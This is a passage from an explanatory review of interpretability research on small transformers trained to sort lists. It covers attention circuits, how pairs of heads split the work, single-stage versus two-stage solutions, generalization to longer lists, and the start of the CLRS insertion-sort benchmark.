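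No number occurs twice in a list, so the next output is always the current number's successor, the next larger number in the list. This makes the successor the natural intermediate concept. The network doesn't need to compute an element's rank or count inversions. It also doesn't need a record of the numbers it has already used, because they are never larger than the current one. *Improving Length-Generalization in Transformers via Task Hinting* (Awasthi and Gupta, 2023) also treats the successor as a building block of sorting, and trains transformers to find it alongside the main task.

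### Two tables made from the weights

To see what one attention head does, let $t_a$ be a row of zeros with a single 1 at the place of token $a$. Multiplying it by the embedding matrix $W_E$ gives the token's embedding. The head multiplies this by $W_Q$ to get a query and by $W_K$ to get a key. Apart from the constant $\sqrt{d_k}$, the attention score from token $a$ to token $b$ is

$$(t_a W_E W_Q)(t_b W_E W_K)^T = t_a\,\big(W_E W_Q W_K^T W_E^T\big)\,t_b^T$$

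The product in the large brackets is the same for every list. It is called the query-key circuit:

$$W_{QK} = W_E W_Q W_K^T W_E^T$$

With 52 tokens, this table has 52 rows and 52 columns. The entry in row 3, column 5 is the score from 3 to 5.

The head also determines what an attended token adds to the output. It multiplies the token's embedding by $W_V$ and then by $W_O$, and the unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the result into a score for each possible output. This product is the output-value circuit:

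$$W_{OV} = W_E W_V W_O W_U$$

Row 5 of this table shows how much full attention to 5 raises or lowers each output. Elhage and colleagues introduced this way of splitting up an attention head in 2021. The two formulas leave out token positions and layer normalization, a step in many transformers that rescales the numbers at each position.

The table below shows invented scores from row 3 of the query-key circuit for the list 8, 3, 5, just after the network has produced 3. The softmax function turns these scores into shares of attention.

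| Token | Score from 3 | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 11.8% |
| 5 | 6 | 87.5% |
| 3 (unsorted list) | 0 | 0.2% |
| separator | 0 | 0.2% |
| 3 (sorted list) | 0 | 0.2% |

Suppose also that in the output-value circuit, each number adds 10 to its own output score when it receives full attention, and nothing to the others. The output 5 then scores 8.75, the output 8 scores 1.18, and the rest stay near 0. A second softmax gives 5 a probability of about 99 per cent. At the next position the current number is 5, and only 8 is larger, so the head attends to 8 and copies it. The separator has no successor, so its row must favour small numbers, which makes 3 the first output.

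McDougall found roughly this pattern in the puzzle network. In the query-key table, each number attends mainly to numbers slightly larger than itself. In the output-value table, the large positive entries lie on the diagonal, where each number raises its own output.

But when a list contained three numbers close together, the smallest often attended more to the largest than to the middle one, and the network still produced the right answer. This is possible because attention to a number also slightly raises the outputs just below it and lowers those just above, as the output-value table shows. Suppose that 10 gives 45 per cent of its attention to 11 and 55 per cent to 12, and that full attention to a number adds 10 to its own output, 4 to the output below and −4 to the output above. Then 11 scores 0.45 × 10 + 0.55 × 4 = 6.7, and 12 scores 0.55 × 10 − 0.45 × 4 = 3.7. A metric based on attention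 alone, like the one Bhalla and colleagues used, would count this as an error. A similar effect may account for part of the disorder in their agents' scores.

### How two heads share the work

In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) tracked how networks with McDougall's design changed during training. Their standard network had two heads with 48 dimensions each, an embedding dimension of 96, and a vocabulary of the numbers 0 to 50 plus the separator. They trained it on 150,000 lists of ten numbers. Ten numbers can be chosen from 51 in about 12.8 billion ways, so the network could have memorised at most a tiny fraction of the possible answers.

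The network learned to sort within about a hundred training steps. The diagonals of both output-value tables appeared at this stage, and for a while the two heads copied overlapping ranges of numbers. Later they divided the numbers between them, which is called vocabulary-splitting. McDougall had seen this in the puzzle network, where one head handled roughly 28 to 37 and the other most of the rest.

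When trained on other data, the two heads learned copy-suppression. One head copies numbers across the whole vocabulary. The other attends to the same numbers, but the diagonal of its output-value table is negative, so it lowers the outputs that the copying head raises. McDougall and other researchers had earlier found copy-suppression heads in the language model GPT-2.

Urdshals and Urdshals ablated each head by replacing its output with its average over the dataset. Without the suppressing head, which subtracts from the right answer, accuracy didn't change, but the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) rose slightly and the output probabilities became less concentrated. The suppressing head therefore makes an already accurate network somewhat more confident. In GPT-2, by contrast, the earlier study found evidence that such heads reduce overconfidence. The subtraction could increase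 the sorting network's confidence by lowering the strongest wrong answer more than the right one, but the ablation doesn't test this.

### Measuring simplicity

Urdshals and Urdshals used the local learning coefficient to measure how complex the network was at each stage. It describes how quickly the set of equally good weights shrinks as one becomes stricter about what counts as equally good. If $V(\epsilon)$ is the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the best, then, leaving out a logarithmic factor,

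$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda}$$

and $\lambda$ is the coefficient. Imagine a network with two weights and a loss of $w_1^2 + w_2^2$. The weights with a loss below $\epsilon$ fill a disc of area $\pi\epsilon$, so $\lambda$ is 1. If the second weight has no effect and the loss is just $w_1^2$, they fill a strip of width $2\sqrt{\epsilon}$, and $\lambda$ is ½. Making $\epsilon$ a hundred times smaller shrinks the disc a hundredfold but the strip only tenfold. A low coefficient means that many changes to the weights leave performance almost intact, and in this sense the network is simple.

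The coefficient rose while the network learned to sort, levelled off while the heads overlapped, and fell as the heads split the numbers among themselves. The loss on the training distribution fell further during this last stage. Urdshals and Urdshals conclude that vocabulary-splitting is a simpler solution than overlapping heads, and that networks tend towards simple solutions.

The timing supports this, but the coefficient also fell slightly in a network with one head, which cannot split the vocabulary with other heads, so some of the simplification must have another source. The coefficient is also defined only at a minimum of the loss, which a network in training never quite reaches, so its ordering across stages is more reliable than its values. Still, it did better than a cruder measure, the combined rank of the two circuits' matrices. In a network without layer normalization, the rank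 fell sharply when accuracy was only 20 per cent, while the local learning coefficient fell much later, when the heads began to split the vocabulary.

### Gaps in the training data

Urdshals and Urdshals then found that the arrangement of the heads depends on the gaps between adjacent numbers in the sorted lists. The list 3, 5, 8 has gaps of 2 and 3. Ten random numbers from 0 to 50 have an average gap of 52/11, or about 4.7, and in the standard data the variance of the gaps was 14.7.

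The researchers kept two heads and changed the gaps in four ways. They removed lists with large average gaps until the overall mean gap reached a chosen value, built lists from gaps in a fixed range (such as 2 to 8), varied the length of the lists, and varied the size of the vocabulary. Besides vocabulary-splitting and copy-suppression, they found a third outcome, which they call 1-head sorting. One head's circuits become orders of magnitude smaller than the other's, so that head is effectively switched off. When different seeds produced different outcomes, the table shows the most common one.

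| Change to the lists | 1-head sorting | Copy-suppression | Vocabulary-splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove widely spaced lists | mean 2.0, variance 1.6 | mean 2.2–2.4, variance 2.2–2.7 | mean 2.7–3.3, variance 3.9–6.3 |
| Allow gaps from 2 up to a limit | limit 6–11, variance 2.0–6.8 | limit 12–19, variance 7.6–10.5 | limit 21–27, variance 10.8–11.0 |
| Change the length | 23 and 25 numbers, variance 1.9–2.3 | none | 4–22 numbers, variance 2.6–65.2 |
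| Enlarge the vocabulary | none | none | 102 and 202 tokens, variance 63.9 and 265.8 |

The lists with a limited range of gaps are the most informative. At limits of 9 and above, the mean gap stayed between 5.0 and 5.2, and the length and vocabulary never changed. As the variance of the gaps rose, the networks changed from 1-head sorting to copy-suppression and then to vocabulary-splitting. Because Urdshals and Urdshals set the gaps themselves, this is evidence that the data caused the difference rather than merely correlating with it.

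Variance alone does not determine the result, however. A variance of 3.9 led to vocabulary-splitting when the mean was 2.7, but to 1-head sorting when the mean was 4.8. The mean and variance together do not fully determine it either. Lists of 22 numbers with a mean of 2.3 and a variance of 2.6 led to vocabulary-splitting, while lists of ten with a mean of 2.4 and a variance of 2.7 led to copy-suppression, so the length of the list or the exact shape of the distribution must matter as well. In the series with limited gaps, the largest permitted gap grew along with the variance, so either could be responsible.

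The order of the training data also affects which arrangement a network ends up with. When Urdshals and Urdshals continued training a network with split vocabularies on closely spaced lists, with a mean gap of 2.2, it changed to copy-suppression. When they trained a copy-suppressing network further on the standard lists, it did not change. Two networks can therefore finish training on the same data with different arrangements. The standard data also doesn't always produce pure vocabulary-splitting. In a network with three heads, two split the numbers and the third became a suppressing head.

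### Why close numbers need steeper scores

Networks trained on lists with smaller gaps split the vocabulary into more and smaller ranges, and Urdshals and Urdshals offer an explanation. Suppose the current number is 10, the list also contains 12 and 15, and the attention scores in row 10 fall from left to right with a slope of 1. Then 12 receives $e^3$, or about 20, times as much attention as 15. If the candidates were 12 and 13, the ratio would be only 2.7. Closely spaced lists therefore need steeper slopes, and a head can produce steeper slopes with weights of the same size if each slope covers a shorter range.

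This predicts that the slope times the mean gap should be about constant. To check it, they measured the average slope relative to the size of the weights, and fitted a straight line to its product with the mean gap $\bar\delta$:

$$\text{slope} \times \bar\delta \approx 0.468 + 0.004\,\bar\delta$$

The product is 0.487 at a mean gap of 4.7 and 0.541 at a mean gap of 18.3, so it rises by only 11 per cent while the gap almost quadruples. This agrees well with the explanation, although Urdshals and Urdshals did not change the slopes by hand to test whether the network would then sort a different spacing best.

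The standard network did worse on large gaps, which were rare in training. The parts of its query-key tables that matter only for large gaps accounted for about 0.9 per cent of the training cases. The average loss was between 0.30 and 0.62 when these parts were used, compared with 0.022 to 0.039 for the common parts. McDougall had also found that lists with large jumps could mislead the puzzle network.

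### Training without weight decay

Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step, and many researchers think it pushes networks towards simple solutions. Urdshals and Urdshals removed it to see whether the heads would still specialise. The network could sort by step 133. Between steps 1,985 and 10,066, the local learning coefficient fell substantially and the heads split the vocabulary. The tables were noisier, though, and the division was clear only for numbers below 20. This network reached the lowest loss of any they trained. When they also removed layer normalization, the heads again partly split the vocabulary, mostly for numbers below 20.

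So weight decay makes the split cleaner but isn't necessary for it. It may be necessary for the other two arrangements, copy-suppression and 1-head sorting, which Urdshals and Urdshals explain by weight decay. In their account, a second head helps little if the gaps are regular, so weight decay shrinks it until it can no longer control a range of its own. It then makes small corrections across the whole vocabulary or, on even simpler data, does almost nothing. But both runs without weight decay used the standard lists, so we don't know whether the gaps still determine which of the three arrangements appears without it. A run without weight decay on the closely spaced lists would test the explanation directly.

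### One head, and lists with repeated numbers

In January 2023, Bagiński and Kolly trained one-layer transformers to sort lists without repeats for a hackathon entry, *One Attention Head Is All You Need for Sorting Fixed-Length Lists*. A single attention head was enough. It attended to numbers in the unsorted list that were larger than the current one, with the most weight on those closest in value. Networks with more heads developed more complicated methods. Urdshals and Urdshals later trained a one-head network that developed the same patterns as Bagiński and Kolly's single-head network, which makes the result more credible than a hackathon entry alone would be.

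The other study is a project by Qi and Zhong from a four-day machine-learning course. They compared causal attention with bidirectional attention, in which every position can use the whole input. Their networks had one head and about 15,000 weights, and sorted up to ten numbers from 0 to 9, with repeats. The bidirectional network, which produced the whole sorted list at once, sorted all 4,000 random test lists correctly. A later search through a million harder lists found two failures. The causal network sorted only 98.6 per cent of the random lists correctly, even though its lists always had ten numbers and it could use its own earlier outputs.

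Repeats are the likely reason. The number after an 8 may be another 8, so finding the successor is no longer enough. On lists without repeats, a causal network that used successors passed every possible case. The bidirectional network used another method, which finds the element at place $k$ directly, counting from 0. For a list $a_0, \dots, a_{n-1}$, it chooses the $x$ that maximises

$$f_k(x) = \sum_{i} \min(0,\ a_i - x) + (k + 0.5)\,x$$

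For the list 8, 3, 5 and $k=1$, the values of $f_k$ at 3, 5 and 8 are 4.5, 5.5 and 4, so the method correctly picks 5. Each element smaller than $x$ reduces the slope of $f_k$ by 1, so the function rises until more than $k$ elements are smaller than $x$, and it peaks at the element in place $k$. The method therefore depends on the number of smaller elements, which is close to rank, and does not involve finding a successor.

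Qi and Zhong suspect that the causal network starts learning the successor method because it is easier at first, and then gets stuck in a mixture of the two. To test this, they stopped its queries from depending on the previous output. Its accuracy rose to 100 per cent, which is good evidence that access to that output was the problem. The project was short, though, and they don't report how the results vary across seeds.

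### Reading the weights of larger networks

A probe could easily recover the successor from one of these networks just before its output, because the successor is the output, but it would not show how the network computed it. The two circuits show, without any fitting, which comparison selects the number and how the number reaches the output. They can also reveal weaknesses that a sample of lists would rarely expose. In the network that Qi and Zhong trained on lists without repeats, the numbers ran from 0 to 14 and the largest possible gap was 6. The query-key table gave too little attention to numbers 6 above the current one. Only 9 of the 3,003 possible sorted lists had such a gap, and one of them had the highest loss.

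Conclusions drawn from reading the weights still need to be tested by experiment. The negative diagonal of a suppressing head looks important in the table, but the ablation showed that accuracy didn't depend on it. Urdshals and Urdshals also classified the arrangements by eye, and they describe their account of the circuits as approximate. But the relative size of the two heads' weights, which they hadn't looked at when classifying, cleanly separated the three arrangements.

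Larger transformers usually also contain multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), blocks that pass the numbers at each position through a non-linear function. Suppose the function replaces negative values with 0, and two tokens contribute 3 and −5. Separately they would produce 3 and 0, but together they sum to −2, which becomes 0. A token's effect therefore depends on the tokens around it, so no single row of a table can describe it.

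Extra attention layers make a transformer harder to interpret, even without MLPs. *Query-Key and Output-Value Circuits*, a set of notes on the framework of Elhage and colleagues, describes how one head's output can change where a later head attends or what it copies. If the first layer has two heads, each position enters the second layer with its own embedding and a contribution from each head. A score between two positions then combines 3 × 3 = 9 tables, and the weights of eight of them depend on where the first layer attended in that particular list. What a head copies also becomes harder to interpret. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) calls this the opaque half of attention, because a head's values are long lists of numbers with no reason to match anything a person can name. In a one-layer network, these values go straight to the output, where each number has a meaning.

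McDougall's puzzle from the month before shows the difference in practice. The puzzle, a two-layer network that added numbers, drew fewer strong solutions than its predecessor. In the official solution, McDougall identified where the network stored the sum of two digits but only guessed at how the network calculated it. Large language models add a further problem, attention superposition, in which several attention heads jointly carry out one function and each head takes part in several functions. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic were still reporting preliminary work on this problem in *Progress on Attention* (2025).

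## Two sorting algorithms learned by the same two-layer transformer

Gatmiry and colleagues trained transformers with two layers, each with one attention head and an MLP. As in the one-layer networks, the task was to read a list without repeats and write it out in order, one successor at a time. This requires only one attention layer, so the second was spare. Because a second layer makes it hard to read a network's method from its weights, they relied mainly on removing or changing parts of the network while it sorted.

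The training lists usually had 16 numbers, drawn at random from a range such as 1 to 256. Most transformers add a positional encoding to each embedding, which marks the token's position in the input. The researchers left it out because a network that depends on the positions used in training can't handle longer lists. Each network trained on 60,000 batches of 4,096 new lists and reached 100 per cent accuracy early in training. Every network received the same lists in the same order, so only the random starting weights differed.

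### Removing the second attention layer

Once the networks could sort, the researchers removed the second attention layer and tested them again. Some networks still sorted every list, while others sorted almost none. Without the first attention layer, no network could sort. The paper calls a network's solution single-stage if the network can sort without the second attention layer, and two-stage if it can't.

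A network that sorts perfectly without a layer doesn't need that layer. A collapse in accuracy is harder to interpret. Researchers usually remove a layer by setting its output to zero, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for a network. The later parts may fail simply because they receive unfamiliar input. A common alternative, which Urdshals and Urdshals used, is to replace the output with its average. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes another problem. The language model GPT-2 small scored 0.0 per cent on an arithmetic task before any ablation, so no ablation could have lowered its score. The sorting networks avoid this problem because they started from 100 per cent.

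### The single-stage solution

In a single-stage network, the current number attends most strongly to its successor and more weakly to several larger numbers. Gatmiry and colleagues counted the numbers that received more than 4 per cent of the attention. At the training length, the average was about 3.6 in single-stage networks, compared with 1.5 in both attention layers of two-stage networks.

Sometimes the strongest attention goes to the wrong number and the network still produces the right one, so something after the attention layer must correct the error. Gatmiry and colleagues hypothesize that attention selects a few candidates and that the two MLPs and the unembedding matrix then pick the right one. They did not work out how the MLPs would do this.

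An invented example shows why such a method could fail on consecutive integers. Suppose the current number is 10, the list has 15 larger numbers, and the attention score falls by 0.2 for each increase of 1 in value. The larger numbers might be 25, 40, 55 and so on in a typical training list, but they are 11 through 25 in a list of consecutive integers.

| Larger numbers | Attention to the nearest | To the next | To the one after | Numbers above 4% |
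|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 40, 55, … | 95.0% | 4.7% | 0.2% | 2 |
| 11, 12, 13, …, 25 | 19.1% | 15.6% | 12.8% | 8 |

For the spread-out list, the MLPs' input is almost entirely 25, but for the consecutive list it is a blend of many numbers in which 11 makes up less than a fifth. Such blends would have been very rare in training.

Real single-stage networks fail on such lists, while two-stage networks sort them. Single-stage networks trained on lists of 32 still got 89 per cent of the predictions right on 32 consecutive integers, but each list needs 31 predictions, so they made three or four mistakes per list on average. Random testing would never have found this, because a random list of 32 has a chance of about $10^{-39}$ of being consecutive.

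### The two-stage solution

In two-stage networks, the second attention layer attends most strongly to the correct successor about 99.5 per cent of the time when gaps are of average size, and the first does so about 86 per cent of the time. Gatmiry and colleagues think the first layer mostly handles small gaps and the second large ones.

Two observations support this. As the gap grows, the first layer's attention moves away from the unsorted list and towards the separator and the numbers already sorted, none of which can be the successor. When the researchers removed the second attention layer, most two-stage networks could no longer sort whole lists but still predicted every successor at a gap of 1, while a minority made mistakes even at that gap. The size of the current number also matters. In one breakdown, a network without its second attention layer was close to chance at a gap of 1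 when the current number was small, but nearly perfect when it was above about 250. At a gap of 50, it failed for numbers of every size.

The researchers propose that the layers cooperate for medium gaps. Suppose the current number is 250 and the list also contains 262, 266 and 290. The first layer might attend mostly to 266, which is wrong but close. The first MLP combines 250 and 266 into a new representation, which the second layer uses to calculate its query. This query gives high scores to numbers between 250 and 266, so the second layer finds 262. Because 266 serves as an upper bound on the successor, the second layer only has to rank the few numbers in a narrow window correctly, instead of the whole vocabulary.

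To examine this, they wrote the second layer's attention score as a function of four numbers:

$$s(z,x,t,y) = q(z,x)\cdot k(t,y)$$

Here $z$ is the current number and $t$ is the number it might attend to. The first layer attends from $z$ to $x$, and from $t$ to $y$. Changing $y$ barely affected the score, while changing $x$ moved a band of high scores that stretched from $z$ to $x$. The formula assumes that the second layer's attention uses only the first MLP's output. This was nearly true in 13 of the 15 two-stage networks checked, where cutting off everything else lowered accuracy by at most 0.05 percentage points. The other two, both with a vocabulary of 1,024, also used other information.

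In 23 networks, the researchers then forced the first layer to attend from 250 to a number they chose. The number that the second layer attended to most rose with the chosen number and rarely exceeded it, but levelled off at about 300 however high the chosen number was. When they split the first layer's attention evenly among two, three or four numbers, the second layer followed the smallest of them more closely than their average. Following the smallest is useful for sorting because the successor is the smallest candidate.

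So the first layer influences where the second one attends, roughly as the proposal predicts. Whether this is why the second layer is more accurate is still a hypothesis. One could test it by setting the bound too low, say at 255 when the successor is 262, and checking whether the network misses 262. The relationship also broke down when the chosen number was very close to 250, so an upper bound probably can't explain how these networks sort lists of closely spaced numbers.

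The two-stage solution has an extra intermediate concept, the upper bound, which nobody considering only the one-layer method would think to probe for.

### Forcing attention onto a chosen number

The best evidence for the division of labour comes from a further intervention on 23 two-stage networks, with lists of 32 numbers and a vocabulary of 512. Gatmiry and colleagues forced one attention layer to attend to a chosen number other than the successor, and counted a success if the network then output that number. Producing a predicted mistake is stronger evidence than the general loss of accuracy in an ablation.

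The first layer can affect the output directly or by changing what the second layer attends to. The researchers isolated the direct route by changing the first layer's attention only along the path that bypasses the second attention layer.

At a gap of 1, the success rates varied widely between networks. On about 20 per cent of inputs, forcing either layer alone changed the answer, so both routes can contribute to the same prediction. The first layer's direct route succeeded much less often at a gap of 10 and almost never at 20. Forcing the second layer worked close to 100 per cent of the time at these gaps, so for large gaps the network uses the number that the second layer attends to. The experiment did not alter the route by which the first layer supplies the upper bound, so that layer may still matter at large gaps.

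### Why longer lists separate the two solutions

Two-stage networks trained on lists of 16 sort longer lists almost perfectly, right up to lists that contain every number in the vocabulary. Single-stage networks get worse as the lists grow. The explanation starts from the average gap between neighbours in the sorted list. For $K$ different numbers taken from 1 to $N$, it is

$$\frac{N+1}{K+1}$$

The chance that a given gap is 1 is $K/N$. The table shows these figures for a vocabulary of 256, along with the chance that the three numbers after the current one are the next three integers.

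| Length of list | Average gap | Chance that a gap is 1 | Chance of three gaps of 1 in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.1 | 6% | 0.02% |
| 64 | 4.0 | 25% | 1.5% |
| 128 | 2.0 | 50% | 12% |
| 256 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

A training list of 16 numbers has 15 gaps, and on average about one of them is 1. But training lists rarely contain many numbers close together, which also makes the candidate set large when it happens. At eight times the training length, the first attention layer's candidate set had grown to 8.7 numbers in a single-stage network, compared with 3.1 in a two-stage one.

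Longer lists also spread attention more thinly, even if the numbers are no closer together. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if attention scores stay within fixed limits, every item's share shrinks towards zero in proportion to $1/n$ as the number of items $n$ grows. For example, if one item scores 5 higher than each of the others, it gets 91 per cent of the attention among 16 items but only 37 per cent among 256.

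Yan, Swersky and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Execution Engines*, had seen both problems in transformers trained to sort up to eight numbers. Their networks confused close numbers such as 53 and 54, and attention became blurred when the output was longer than eight numbers. A standard transformer sorted fewer than 10 per cent of lists of 100 correctly. When they added a mask that hides the numbers already sorted, the network correctly sorted all their test lists of that length. Gatmiry and colleagues connect the two problems by noting that longer lists from the same range must contain closer numbers.

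To test this explanation, they varied the training length. Networks trained on lists of 64, where small gaps are common, could sort consecutive integers even with a single-stage solution. Every network also failed abruptly beyond some gap size, and this limit shrank as the training lists got longer and large gaps became rarer. This is good evidence that networks learn to handle the gaps common in their training data. But the number of items changed along with the gaps, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of smaller gaps from the effect of spreading attention over more items. Training on closely spaced lists of 16 would separate the two.

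The evidence that the division of labour itself helps is mostly correlational. Two-stage networks trained on only four numbers varied a lot in how well they sorted longer lists. Those whose first layer attended more to the unsorted list at a gap of 1 did better at length 256, with a correlation of 0.77. Networks with smaller candidate sets also did better. Both results would be expected if the division of labour helps, but a network that sorts more precisely for some other reason might show the same pattern.

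### What decides which solution a network learns

The initialization scale is the standard deviation of a network's random starting weights. Gatmiry and colleagues changed the scale of one layer at a time and trained 100 networks for each setting, with a vocabulary of 128.

| Scale of layer 1 | Scale of layer 2 | Two-stage networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.010 | 26% |
| 0.010 | 0.013 | 100% |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0% |

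A difference this small is therefore enough to determine in advance which solution the network learns. The researchers suggest that a layer with larger starting weights receives larger updates and so develops first. If the first layer learns to sort before the second develops, little error remains for the second to correct. Consistent with this, the second attention layer of a single-stage network almost never attends to the number that the network produces. The researchers demonstrated the effect of the scale, but they present this explanation for it only as plausible. The method also has a small drawback. Some of the networks steered towards the two-stage solution by larger starting weights in the second layer did worse on longer lists.

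Vocabulary size also affects which solution a network learns. With 64 numbers, nearly all networks learned the single-stage solution, and with 512 most learned the two-stage one. Increasing the embedding dimension has the opposite effect. With a vocabulary of 256, every network was two-stage at a dimension of 32, the share fell to half between 60 and 62, and none were two-stage at 80. The paper's hypothesis is that neighbouring numbers are harder for a single layer to distinguish when there are many of them, and easier when the embedding has more dimensions.

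So the wider networks learned the solution that fails on longer lists, although networks of both widths sorted lists of 16 perfectly. This is a reason for caution about widening networks to improve their representations, which Bhalla and colleagues suggest, because they tested each agent only at the length it was trained on.

The results also show that one can learn little from a single training run. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained transformers on addition and counting from hundreds of seeds. At many network sizes, runs with the same data and settings split into two clusters, one with high accuracy on longer inputs and one with low accuracy, so an average over a few seeds would describe neither cluster. As the networks got larger, the share of successful runs changed gradually, but the result for any one seed could jump.

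### Extra heads and extra layers

Two-stage networks beat single-stage ones on longer lists only when each layer has one head. When Gatmiry and colleagues gave each layer two heads, the single-stage networks also sorted longer lists, and so did networks with just one two-headed layer, which have no second stage. Either a second stage or a second head can therefore produce length generalization. The two heads may divide the numbers between them and so attend more sharply, as in the one-layer networks of Urdshals and Urdshals, but Gatmiry and colleagues did not examine how their two-headed networks sort.

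They also trained 50 networks with four layers and one head per layer. When all layers had the same initialization scale, the networks needed two, three or all four attention layers to sort. When the researchers lowered the scale of the last three layers, 14 of the 50 learned to sort with only the first. Those 14 failed on longer lists, while every network that used at least two layers succeeded. But the deeper networks showed no clean division by gap size, and their candidate sets did not get smaller from layer to layer, so the mechanisms found in two-layer networks can't be the general reason why extra layers help.

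The single-stage solution uses fewer parts, but about a quarter of the networks didn't learn it at equal scales, and the ones that did were worse on longer lists. This complicates the idea that networks tend towards simple solutions and that these generalize best.

### Earlier studies of two-layer sorting

Li and McClelland (2022), in *Systematic Generalization and Emergent Structures in Transformers Trained on Structured Tasks*, had already observed sorting being divided between two layers. Each item had a shape, a colour and a texture, with five possible values for each. The network had to sort by shape, then colour, then texture. Each item in a list carried a random label instead of its position, and the labels increased from left to right. Training covered the full range of labels, so a list of 50 items contained only familiar labels, even though the training lists had at most 25 items.

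Networks with two layers of one head each predicted 99.6 per cent of item features correctly on the longer lists. Single-layer networks reached 76.5 per cent with one head and 91.0 per cent with two, although they were wider to compensate for having fewer weights. In the two-layer networks, the first layer attended mainly to unsorted items of the same shape as the current one, and the second almost exclusively to the next item in the output. This pattern was consistent across all four training seeds. No single-stage solution appeared, probably because the task is harder for one layer, although four failed runs don't prove that one layer could never do it. In a later paper, *Representations and Computations in Transformers That Support Generalization on Structured Tasks* (2023), Li and McClelland report that the representations in a layer prioritize information that guides attention over information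 needed only for the output.

Awasthi and Gupta studied ordinary number lists with repeats. They compared a two-layer network's internal state with each number's output-layer vector. For the list 5, 17, 43, 78, 92, the state at the separator after the first attention layer best matched 5, the minimum. At 43 in the sorted list, the state after the second attention layer matched both 43 and the next number, 78. The last MLP then removed most of the match with 43.

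Gatmiry and colleagues note the resemblance to their two-stage solution. The resemblance may be only partial, because Awasthi and Gupta did not remove the second attention layer to see whether the network needed it. Unlike the two-stage networks, Awasthi and Gupta's standard networks also sorted fewer than 1 per cent of lists of 100 correctly after training on lists of up to 20. But repeats make the task harder, and their embeddings had 1,024 dimensions, so the two sets of networks are hard to compare.

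Training on the right intermediate concept can help. When the model was also trained to find the successor, with some extra repeats in the training data, accuracy at length 100 rose to 92.6 per cent. Its internal states then matched the minimum and the successor more reliably on long lists. A different extra task, finding which of two numbers occurs less often, made sorting worse.

In another improvement, Awasthi and Gupta reduced the spreading of attention directly by multiplying the attention scores by $\beta \ln n$, where $n$ is the length of the list and the network learns $\beta$. Going from 16 items to 256 doubles $\ln n$, so if the best item's score leads by 5, that lead becomes 10, and the item gets 99 per cent of the attention instead of 37. Without any extra task, this raised accuracy at length 100 from 0 to 45.2 per cent.

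### Finding only the smallest number

Gatmiry and colleagues also trained two-layer transformers to find just the minimum of a list, the first step of sorting. The lists had 16 numbers from 1 to 4,096, with repeats allowed. Single-stage and two-stage solutions appeared again, but here the single-stage networks did better on longer lists.

The two solutions have different weaknesses. Two-stage networks make more mistakes when many numbers lie close to the minimum, and single-stage networks when there are repeats. The researchers suggest a reason for the trouble with repeats. Suppose the minimum has an attention score of $a_1$, and each of $n$ copies of the second-smallest number has a score of $a_2$. The minimum gets more attention than all the copies together only if

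$$e^{a_1} > n\,e^{a_2}, \quad\text{or}\quad a_1 - a_2 > \ln n$$

With 20 copies, the difference has to be more than 3. A second layer might help produce such large differences, but this is a hypothesis. The paper doesn't explain why two-stage networks have trouble with numbers close to the minimum.

It does explain why that weakness matters more in long lists. The average gap between the smallest and second-smallest numbers shrinks from about 240 in a random list of 16 to about 16 in a list of 256, while the second-smallest number still occurs more than once in only about 3 per cent of the longer lists. Longer lists therefore mostly expose the weakness of the two-stage networks, whereas in sorting they expose the weakness of the single-stage networks. Which solution generalizes better depends on which inputs become common, and the number of layers in use isn't enough to tell which it will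 be.

On a third task, the network had to pay out an amount by repeatedly subtracting the largest coin that fits. The split was less clear here, because many networks fell between the two types, but networks that relied more on the second layer again tended to do better with larger sets of coins.

Even the better of two learned solutions may not be exact at every length. In a related task, a network must find the item with the highest priority in a set and name its class. According to *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026), a published network with ordinary attention was right on 22.6 per cent of sets of 4,096 items. The paper's own network compares priorities directly inside the attention layer and makes an all-or-nothing choice when tested. After training on sets of 5 to 16 items, it was right on at least 99.95 per cent of sets at every size up to 16,384. With the direct comparison but soft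 attention weights instead of the all-or-nothing choice, accuracy at 4,096 items was 42 per cent.

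## A network trained on the steps of insertion sort

The sorting networks of Bhalla, Gatmiry and their colleagues learned only from rewards or correct answers, so researchers had to work out afterwards which steps the networks took. In the field of neural algorithmic reasoning, researchers also train networks on the steps of a known algorithm. They hope that a network that has learned the right step can repeat it as many times as a longer list requires.

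### The CLRS benchmark

Much of this work uses the benchmark introduced in *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022). CLRS is the initials of the four people who wrote a standard algorithms textbook. The benchmark contains recorded runs of 30 algorithms from that book, including insertion sort, bubble sort, quicksort and heapsort.

Every problem is a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges. In sorting, each element of the list is a node with its value and original position, and edges join every node to every other. The network outputs a pointer for each element, which should point to the element before it in sorted order, or to itself if it is the smallest. For the list (3,2,6,1,5,4), 4 should point to 3, and 1 to itself.

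An encoder turns the inputs into a vector for each node, a processor updates these vectors, and a decoder turns the result into predictions. The processor is a graph neural network, in which nodes exchange messages along the edges. If $z_u$ is the vector at node $u$ and $e_{uv}$ describes the edge from $u$ to $v$, then in a common version

$$m_{u\to v} = M(z_u, z_v, e_{uv}), \qquad z_v' = U\big(z_v,\ \max_u m_{u\to v}\big)$$

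Here $M$ and $U$ are small trained networks, and the maximum applies to each entry of the messages separately. The same processor runs once for every step of the algorithm.

The network must also predict hints, which are recorded intermediate states of the algorithm. The hints for insertion sort are the position $j$ that the algorithm has reached, the position $i$ where the element from $j$ belongs, and the pointers that give the current order of the list.

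| Step | Element inserted | $j$ | $i$ | Order given by the pointers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 | 1 | (3,2,6,1,5,4) |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | (2,3,6,1,5,4) |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | (2,3,6,1,5,4) |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | (1,2,3,6,5,4) |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | (1,2,3,5,6,4) |
| 5 | 4 | 6 | 4 | (1,2,3,4,5,6) |

The textbook version of insertion sort moves an element left one place at a time. The benchmark records each insertion as a single step, because a graph network can compare an element with all the others at once. Sorting a list of 16 elements therefore takes 15 steps.

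Training reduces the errors in the answer and in the hints together:

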